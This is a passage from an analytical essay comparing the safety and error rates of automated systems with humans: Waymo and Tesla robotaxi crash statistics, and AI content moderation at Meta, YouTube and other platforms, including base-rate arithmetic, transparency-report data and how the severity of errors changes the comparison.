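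Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported a rate of 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, though with 64 crashes, random variation alone would put the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo finds with its own benchmark.

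The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. The company has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with an injury rate 84% below its benchmark.

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because Waymo has driven a great deal there. Part of the difference between IIHS's 35% and Waymo's 90% comes from the kind of crash counted, since IIHS includes damage to vehicles and Waymo's figure covers only injuries. The benchmark may account for more of it. IIHS describes no weighting by neighbourhood, and if Waymo drives mostly in the busiest parts of the city, the comparison with the whole city is too strict. More than 80% of Waymo's miles also date from after the study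 period, so the software may have improved. Even if all these explanations are wrong, Waymo still did better than people in San Francisco, though by much less than its own figures suggest.

The study probably understates Waymo's advantage because of differences in crash reporting. It includes every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but human drivers often don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums, and about half of all crashes go unreported. IIHS also notes that driverless cars carry expensive sensors, so even a light impact can push the damage above the reporting threshold.

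IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current data collection system can't support continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

### Objections to the comparison

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury counts, but they can't explain most of the result. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, raised this objection in 2026. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and even an occupied one has no driver. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and its injury rates for pedestrians and cyclists, who are never inside the car, are 93% and 86% below the benchmark. Airbag deployments are an even better test, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle are 82% below the benchmark, the same as injury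 crashes.

A more basic worry is that the mileage comes from Waymo. IIHS had to use it too, so its study judges crashes independently but relies on the company's mileage to calculate crash rates. To change the conclusion, though, Waymo would have to have claimed more than five times its true mileage, because human drivers would have 182 injury crashes, about as many as Waymo had, in 48 million miles. A much smaller error would matter for a gap like the 35% in San Francisco.

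Waymo drives in chosen areas with little snow. The human benchmark comes from the same counties, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair there, but nobody can apply the result to a winter in Minneapolis. Waymo can also stop driving when conditions get bad, as it did during the San Francisco blackout and the November storm, while the human benchmark includes people who had to drive home on such days. Suspensions have been too short to account for much of an 82% difference, but they would matter more in a city where Waymo had to suspend service every time it snowed.

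The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo evaluates collision avoidance against a higher standard, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

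It is still possible to calculate what share of human crashes would have to involve impaired or distracted drivers for the objection to hold. Suppose these drivers were involved in half of all human injury crashes but drove almost none of the miles. Other drivers would then have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the share reached 82%. For police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, it would disappear at 35%, so it is unclear whether Waymo avoids minor collisions there better than a careful driver does.

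Insurance claims help address another part of the objection, that ordinary cars are older and lack modern safety features. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found that bodily injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven cars and 90% below those for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer human-driven cars were somewhat safer, but car age explained little of the difference.

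The right comparison for a robotaxi depends on which driver it replaces. If the passenger would otherwise have driven home from a bar, even the average driver is too high a standard. If the passenger would have called a taxi, the robotaxi should be compared with professional drivers, but Waymo says no public data on their crashes and mileage are good enough for that comparison.

Waymo's crash rate is the joint result of its cars and the remote agents who assist them, and no one outside the company can separate their contributions. Waymo replies that an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice, but that finding doesn't show how much the agents contribute. The safety result still stands, but it is evidence for removing the driver while keeping remote agents available, not for removing the agents as well.

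The comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers exclude such vehicles too. The comparison also doesn't count a stalled robotaxi delaying an ambulance, as happened during the blackout, because that isn't a crash.

These objections do not overturn step 1 for Waymo's injury crashes. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places and conditions where Waymo operates. The advantage is smaller and less certain for minor crashes.

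### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles are not enough for a firm comparison. Suppose fatal events happen at random at a rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is

P = e^(−r × n)

which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n.

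In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Under the statistical rule of three, this distance is 3 divided by the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

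Waymo's total at the end of June was just short of this and must have passed it within days. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. Each death raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its category of serious injury "or worse" includes them, so at most three of the crashes in its comparison can have been fatal, not counting any whose police reports are missing. At the national rate, driving the same distance would have led to about three deaths. Even a fleet no safer than average would be quite likely to have only one or two deaths over that distance. Waymo accepts that it can't yet show a statistically significant difference in fatalities.

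The national rate is also a rough benchmark for Waymo, because it includes rural highways and freeways. A proper comparison would use the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers on the same city streets. If that rate is lower than the national one, Waymo will need more miles than the table shows.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Lambert reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 43 years, and Waymo would replace its software many times in that period. Its record already combines every version since 2020, although recent versions count most because nearly a fifth of the miles date from April to June 2026.

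The same rule helps in reading Waymo's results by city. Its serious-injury crash rate in Atlanta is 100% below the human benchmark because it had no such crashes there in 8.6 million miles. With that few miles, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million, above the human rate there of 0.22. Waymo also had no such crashes in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, so its true rate there is probably below 0.045 per million, less than a third of the human rate in that city.

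Until deaths can be compared directly, serious injuries are the best substitute. If a fixed share of serious crashes were fatal, 95% fewer serious crashes would mean 95% fewer fatal ones. But software might fail in unusual ways. People usually brake at the last moment, while a car that never recognises an obstacle may hit it at full speed, so its crashes could be rarer but deadlier. Waymo has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that only software makes.

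### Tesla and other operators

Most other companies' crash rates aren't public, although their crash counts are. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, which Amazon owns. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, we can't tell whether these counts are high or low.

Tesla's robotaxis at first carried a safety monitor in the front seat. The company began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and now publishes mileage in a weekly safety report. According to Lambert, the cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard in the week ending 18 October. That exceeded Waymo's spring average of 406,000 miles a week in the city, and Elon Musk said the race "was never a real contest". Across all cities, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's average.

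In early operation with monitors, Tesla's robotaxis appeared to crash more often than human drivers. Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. Fortune also used a human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, based on NHTSA data, which would make the robotaxis' rate more than eight times as high.

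Both multiples are too uncertain to take at face value. The figure of one crash every 500,000 miles is very close to the national rate when crashes are counted instead of crashed vehicles, so it seems to contain the error described above. Correcting that error alone lowers the multiple of eight to about five. The robotaxi count also includes crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, the 17 crash descriptions that Tesla published in May 2026, after withholding them as confidential business information, showed that the automated system was not at fault in most cases.

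In July, Tesla announced more than 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. "Notable" isn't a category in any crash database. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counted about six crashes of cars without monitors that Tesla had reported in May and June. Senator Markey's office (2026) has also accused Tesla of comparing different kinds of crashes in its safety claims for the supervised system it sells to drivers.

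Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles driven without monitors through September. That is about 12 per million miles, compared with 17.5 in the early period with monitors. The software and the cities changed in the meantime, so the difference does not show that monitors raised the crash rate.

Whether 12 crashes per million miles is worse than human driving depends on how many of the crashes were serious enough to report to the police. If 22% were, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles, which is below the human rate of 4.06 in that study. But NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in 2025, before these crashes, so the share is probably higher. At 50%, Tesla's rate would be 6 per million, above the human rate. Motorhead's crash count therefore can't establish the claim in its title that the robotaxis have become less safe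 than people.

By contrast, the limited injury figures suggest that Tesla's cars may well injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. It may be the September crash in Dallas described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and one of its two passengers later reported seeking medical care. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, average drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes in 2 million miles, and the chance of one or none would be only about 1%. However, Tesla also drives in other cities with different rates, and the comparison depends heavily on Tesla reporting injuries completely.

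Some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Motorhead found five such cases, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Electrek (2026) describes one from July 2025 in which the remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In another, the remote driver ran into a construction barricade. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 contain no similar case. These crashes count against Tesla's robotaxis although people caused them, which is fair if the service can't run without remote drivers.

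Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. A crash rate can't be calculated without the Cybercab's own mileage.

A fair comparison between companies would need each fleet's mileage, split by vehicle, city and type of road, and by whether a monitor or remote driver was in control. NHTSA could require companies to report this along with the crash reports it already collects. Waymo already publishes much of it without obvious commercial harm.

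### From fewer crashes to no driver

Even if robotaxis crash less per mile, the total number of crashes falls only if they replace enough human driving. Waymo argues that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That calculation is mistaken, because the break-even point depends on how many robotaxi miles it takes to replace one human-driven mile. At injury crash rates of 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, the break-even point is 5.6 robotaxi miles. A Waymo car could drive five miles, some of them without passengers, for every human-driven mile it replaced, and there would still be slightly fewer injury crashes. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a walk or an evening at home adds a little risk however good the software is, because it replaces no driving.

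For most taxi trips, five miles for one is a generous margin, and step 2 holds. Step 3 is then reasonable for Waymo in the cities where it has a long record, leaving aside how severe and how concentrated the remaining mistakes are. Step 3 doesn't extend to every company that calls its cars driverless. A new operator with 2 million miles can't rely on the safety record of one with 271 million, because the two run different software.

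## Error rates of automated and human moderation

Meta argues that language models make mistakes less often than the human moderators they replace, and Waymo argues the same about driverless cars and human drivers. Meta's claim is harder to test because a person has to judge whether a removal was a mistake, and that person may also be wrong.

### What counts as a mistake

A single error rate combines different kinds of wrong decisions. Some are slips that almost anyone would correct on a second look, as when a tired reviewer presses the wrong button or a program mistakes a video about lawn care for drug content because its title is "grass dealer". In other cases, careful people read an ambiguous post differently, or they agree about the post but disagree about the rule. The rules also change. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so some removals that were correct in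 December would have been mistakes a month later.

The labellers in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.50, halfway between chance and complete agreement. When violations are rare, this is less agreement than it sounds. If two reviewers each mark a share m of all posts as hateful and their agreement score is κ, the share of posts that both of them mark is

x = m² + κ × m × (1 − m)

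If two reviewers each mark 1% of posts as hateful and their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, is 0.50, both mark the same post as hateful about 0.5% of the time. They give the same answer on 99% of posts because nearly all posts are plainly harmless, but each marks only about half of the posts that the other marks as hateful. If the first reviewer's labels are treated as correct, the second has a precision and recall of about 50%, despite being just as competent. A model with the same scores would seem very inaccurate even though it performed as well as a human reviewer.

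When Meta measures the precision of its moderation, two people may label the same sample, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes make mistakes. If the first two misread a post in the same way, the third reviewer doesn't correct the error, because they are only consulted when the first two disagree.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that better models won't solve this problem. Moderators have traditionally worked out what a rule means by discussing borderline cases, and a community's norms change as its members argue about them. A platform that writes its policy into a prompt for a language model loses much of that discussion. The model's developer may also have given it instructions that take priority over the platform's. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models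 should only assist human decisions.

The argument is convincing about who should settle the meaning of a rule but weaker on individual decisions, because a contractor with 30 seconds per post is also applying a condensed written policy and has no time to discuss it. A platform could keep a small group of people to argue over hard cases and revise the policy while leaving most routine decisions to software.

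### A million posts

Even when people agree on which posts break the rules, software wrongly flags many posts if violations are rare, and hate speech is rarer than the violations in the earlier example of 100,000 posts. Suppose that 0.29% of one million posts are hateful, as on Twitter, and that the software catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
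|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,610 | 290 | 2,900 |
| Harmless | 9,971 | 987,129 | 997,100 |
| Total | 12,581 | 987,419 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2,610 of the 12,581 flags are correct, so precision is 21%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the software gets right, is 98.97%. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.71% accurate, so a platform's claim of 99% accuracy is of little use without the other two figures.

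To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 3,400 harmless posts, instead of one in 100. Alternatively, people can check the flags. If reviewers judge nine in ten posts correctly, whether hateful or harmless, they confirm 2,349 of the correct flags and 997 of the wrong ones, which raises precision to 70%. Checking takes 105 hours at 30 seconds a post, and the number of hateful posts left up rises from 290 to 551 because the reviewers wrongly clear some of them. Even with this error rate, the reviewers prevent about 9,000 wrong removals because the software flags so many harmless posts.

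### Models against professional reviewers

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work at Zefr, and the task was to keep advertisements away from unsuitable content. They used a third of the videos to test detection of drugs, alcohol and tobacco, a third for death, injury and military conflict, and a third for children's content, which some advertisers must avoid by law. Reviewers and models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The table gives results for five of the models. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score.

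| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The reviewers were clearly more accurate than Flash-Lite but much more expensive. By these figures, they made about 41 mistakes and Flash-Lite made about 158. The reviewers therefore cost $946 more and avoided about 117 mistakes, or roughly $8 per mistake. That is a very low price for catching a credible death threat, though few advertisers would pay it to avoid appearing next to a beer bottle.

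The study overstates its reviewers' accuracy because it treated their own labels as the correct answers. A senior colleague checked a sample and corrected the mistakes found there. Outside that sample, a wrong human label counted as right, and a model that disagreed with it was marked wrong. In one case the check helped the models. All six correctly classified a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter as violent, the reviewer missed it, and the senior colleague agreed with the models.

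The sample was also very unlike a social media feed, since 55% of the videos were risky. The table's figures imply that the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the harmless videos and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 23%. At those rates, the reviewers' precision on the million posts above would be about 10% instead of 98%, and Gemini's would be about 1% instead of 84%. Real reviewers would probably do better than 10%, because people's false alarms tend to fall when targets are rare. But precision measured on a balanced test set can't be applied to a platform, for people or machines.

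All six models are now well behind the best, so the measured gap between people and machines is out of date. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten newer models, six general-purpose language models and four specialised moderation models, on items from seven existing safety benchmarks. Half of the items should have been flagged. One model flagged 85% of the harmless items, while another missed 54% of the harmful ones. A platform that chose a model by overall accuracy would not know whether the model would remove too much or too little.

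All six general-purpose models were also overconfident. Hu reduced their calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6 by adjusting each model's confidence scores with a single fitted number, called a temperature. This helps a platform set a sensible threshold for escalation. However, it does not change the model's answers or the order of its confidence scores, so any mistakes among the model's most confident decisions remain there.

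### Easy and hard content

Software is most accurate when a person has already made the judgement, as when it matches uploads to known images of child sexual abuse. Hardly any context would make such an image acceptable, so a match needs no further interpretation. Spam is also relatively easy to detect, because software can rely mostly on the senders' behaviour, such as posting the same link from hundreds of new accounts, rather than on the meaning of the message.

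Matching fails on new videos because they aren't on file, so a model or a person has to judge them. Harrison Dupré notes that Futurism found Meta leaving up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them.

Hate speech, satire and news are harder to moderate because the words or pictures alone don't show whether a post breaks the rules. The same footage of a killing can be propaganda on one account and journalism on another, and a slur can be an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends. Posts that break several rules at once are also difficult. Most of the models that Dong and colleagues tested were good at leaving harmless posts alone, often classifying more than 93% of them correctly, but even the best failed to identify every violation in a post that contained more than one. One violation is enough to remove a post, so missing the others matters more for deciding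 how urgent a case is or whether to call the police.

Language also makes a large difference. Levi and colleagues found that the models did worse outside English. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction". The Twitter study also found a gap between English and other languages.

For smaller languages, though, the realistic alternative to a mediocre model may be no review at all. A model that can read Amharic is better than a queue with no Amharic-speaking moderator. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta (2026) reports that its new ones work in the languages of 98% of people online. That figure measures only language coverage, and Meta gives no error rate for any of the languages.

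### YouTube sends its reviewers home

The first large trial of moderation with far fewer people came about by accident. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a human check. Its transparency figures for the quarters before and after were approximately these:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
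|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. Users appealed just under 3% of removals, about the same share as before, so more appeals alone do not explain the rise in successful ones. YouTube brought back more human review later that year.

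YouTube had fewer people to check the software's flags and also chose to remove more videos on suspicion, so the figures do not show how much the reviewers had contributed. In areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to avoid leaving harmful videos up. With its old thresholds, the software would have wrongly removed fewer videos and missed more harmful ones.

The overall error rate cannot be calculated from the appeals either. Only 1.4% of removed videos were reinstated, but most people whose videos were removed never appealed. The episode does show that reviewers had been stopping many false positives, as would be expected when violations are rare. The 50% figure is not a sound basis for judging a current language model, because the software of 2020 was far cruder.

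### Meta's fall in mistakes

Meta began to reduce its use of automated moderation in January 2025, but reversed course a year later. Under the 2025 change, its software would look mainly for illegal and severe material, and the company would usually wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that using automated systems to look for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind his statement. In December 2024 the company removed millions of posts and other items a day, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

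Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a drop of more than 75% in weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States. By the third quarter the drop was more than 90% worldwide, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. In three months, the company counted at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

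Most of this improvement probably came from removing less content, since mistakes fell far more than precision rose. If the share of removals that were wrong went from 15% to 10% while the number of wrong removals fell by 90%, total removals must have fallen by 85%. The real drop may have been smaller, because the figures may not cover the same removals. At 90% precision, 36.5 million mistakes would mean about 365 million removals in a quarter, a count so high that it very likely includes spam, unlike the December estimate, which excluded it.

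EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and that removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Some of the posts Meta stopped removing were harmless, and others were allowed under its looser rules, but some must have been violations it no longer caught. A platform can reduce wrong removals by removing less, so a fall in false positives is an improvement only if false negatives haven't risen to match.

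### Language models replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would again automate more of its moderation, this time with more advanced AI systems. It promised to deploy them only once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. People would still make high-risk decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

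In early results published by Meta, its new systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had noticed, and user reports about accounts impersonating the most frequently copied celebrities fell by more than 80%. In one case, the software detected a stolen account from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. These are mostly frauds and commercial abuses, in which the software can combine many signals that a person would struggle to see together. The results don't cover hate speech, satire or news.

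Meta's language models, which had replaced about half of human review requests by June, check advertisements as well as posts. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) overstates the next step. The 90% goal covers only some kinds of content and is not a plan to dismiss 90% of reviewers.

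In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had lost their accounts by mistake often found that AI also handled their appeals. The employees who complained in November about missed nuance in languages other than English also told the Guardian that Meta was removing legitimate posts and that users now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One said that Meta was trying to "gut all human reviewers". Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Reports differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that they lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

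The bdnews24.com summary also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. The count depends on who contacts the group and how hard the group looks, and it has no denominator, so it can't give an error rate. Still, one would expect this kind of rise if the employees were right.

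Employees have reason to think poorly of the systems that just replaced their colleagues, and they see more of the systems' failures than successes because the failures are what reach their desks. Meta has at least as strong a reason to think well of the systems. It responds that in its latest tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

### What Meta's test leaves out

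Meta has not given a starting point for these percentages, so they could describe very different systems. If reviewers found 500 of 1,000 violations and wrongly removed 50 harmless posts, the models would find 550 violations, miss 450, and wrongly remove about 44 harmless posts. If reviewers found 900 violations, the models would find 990 and miss only 10.

An average can also improve while the hardest cases get worse. Suppose a tenth of the reviewers' mistakes are in smaller languages. If the models made twice as many mistakes in those languages but about a quarter fewer elsewhere, they would still make 13% fewer overall. Meta's average and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. To check, outsiders would need the results by language and by type of violation, which Meta's statement doesn't include.

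The result also depends on which people the models were compared with. An outside contractor rushing through a queue sets a lower standard than a specialist with time to look up the context. Outperforming the contractors Meta was paying for is a fair reason to replace that service, but it doesn't show that the models are better than the human review Meta could afford. Comparing a model with a person also leaves out the option of using both, which can be more accurate than either alone if their mistakes differ.

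Some mistakes fall outside a test of this kind. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes one from 17 October, when the No Kings coalition held a national day of protest and encouraged Americans to vote early. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes at the busiest time of the day. A spokesman first blamed an unusually high rate of activity. The next day he said that security systems had detected somebody using an AI tool to read profiles and posts in rapid bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down.

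In the same month, President Lula's re-election campaign in Brazil complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts. It also complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner) into "future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced tighter restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment as well.

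There is no evidence in either country that a language model misread a post. A security system suspended the protesters' account, and the trouble in Brazil involved translation and limits on sharing. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether models classify posts better than people do. But the users still lost their audience, and a test that only measures how accurately rule-breaking posts are identified would count none of these failures. When the Brazilian court demanded answers, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account.

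TikTok has automated at least as much. In 2025 it put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk by moving some of the work to other European offices and relying more on AI, and workers in Berlin went on strike over plans to replace a moderation team of about 150. TikTok said at the time that about 85% of its removals of rule-breaking content were automated. It reports its own accuracy figures under European law.

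### European transparency data

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to disclose their use of automation by sending a record of each moderation decision to a public database and by publishing regular reports with totals and error rates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the records with the reports for the second half of 2025, the first period in which the reports had to follow a common template. The eight platforms in the study sent the database 630 million records in those six months.

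Platforms' reports and their database records often disagree about how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked almost all its records as involving no automation, although it acted on posts nearly instantly. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated.

The platforms' reports and the database also differ in the number of actions they record. YouTube reported 30 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertisements, while the database contains about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, compared with 150,000 in the database. Facebook's two totals, 172 million and 184 million, are fairly close.

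The error rates look like the most useful part of the reports. They are the platforms' own figures for their automated systems, and three percentages for each platform are enough to test whether they are comparable. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of posts, the share of violations in that set must be

(1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

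The last column applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Rounding makes the results approximate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
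| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

Facebook and TikTok seem to have measured different things. Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample of all posts, most of which are harmless. TikTok's are consistent with a sample in which almost every post broke the rules, such as posts the software had already flagged. High recall is easy to achieve in such a sample because it excludes the violations the software never noticed. TikTok's 94% recall may be higher than Facebook's 52% only because its sample was easier, so the figures don't show that TikTok catches a larger share of violations.

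Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of posts, because together they imply that more than 100% of the posts were violations. They may be averages of separate results for different countries or kinds of content. Other platforms' figures could be averages too, in which case the last column is also wrong for them. YouTube probably counted only a narrow class of automated decisions as catches, since its recall of 0.15% would otherwise mean that its software missed nearly every violation.

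The law also requires these figures for each official EU language, which would help test the complaint that models do worse outside English. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven and Pinterest gave no breakdown, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Reporting problems also predate the new template. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion records from around the 2024 European elections and found that the database's initial problems persisted a year after its launch.

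Outsiders can avoid relying on platforms' own figures by labelling posts themselves. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports such a check on Bluesky, a smaller social network that moderates with both people and software. Two of the researchers judged every post in their collection by Bluesky's own categories. They agreed that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had acted on were harmful, well below the precision that most of the large platforms report for themselves. They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts to be harmful, nine times the share of hateful tweets in the Twitter study, although Bluesky's categories cover much more than hate. Because only two people labelled the posts, the remaining 16.3% will include differences in interpretation between the researchers and Bluesky's moderators as well as Bluesky's mistakes.

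## How severity, reversibility and shared errors change the balance

Meta reports that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people. If that figure is a simple tally, wrongly hiding a joke counts as much as wrongly closing someone's account on suspicion of child abuse. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, of which 99 are hidden posts that each do 1 unit of harm and one is a wrongful account ban that does 200. The total is 299 units. Software that makes 13% fewer mistakes, with 84 hidden posts and three wrongful bans, would do 684 units of harm, more than twice as much.

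An average error rate doesn't show how severe each error is, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly the harm occurs, or whether many copies of the system make the same mistake at once.

### Five errors compared

| Error | How grave | Can anyone undo it? | How fast the harm arrives | Do copies make it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a permitted post as spam | Slight | Yes, by restoring the post | Hours or days | Often, if a filter rule is wrong |
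| Banning an innocent user for child abuse material | Severe for the user | Only in part | At once, and it grows | Sometimes, after a faulty update |
| Leaving up a live-streamed attack | Severe | No, once people have copied it | Minutes | Yes, for copies the software can't recognise |
| Deleting evidence of a war crime | Severe, but perhaps only years later | Only if someone kept a copy | Months or years | Yes, across similar footage |
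| Hitting a pedestrian | Up to death | No | Seconds | Seldom at the same moment |

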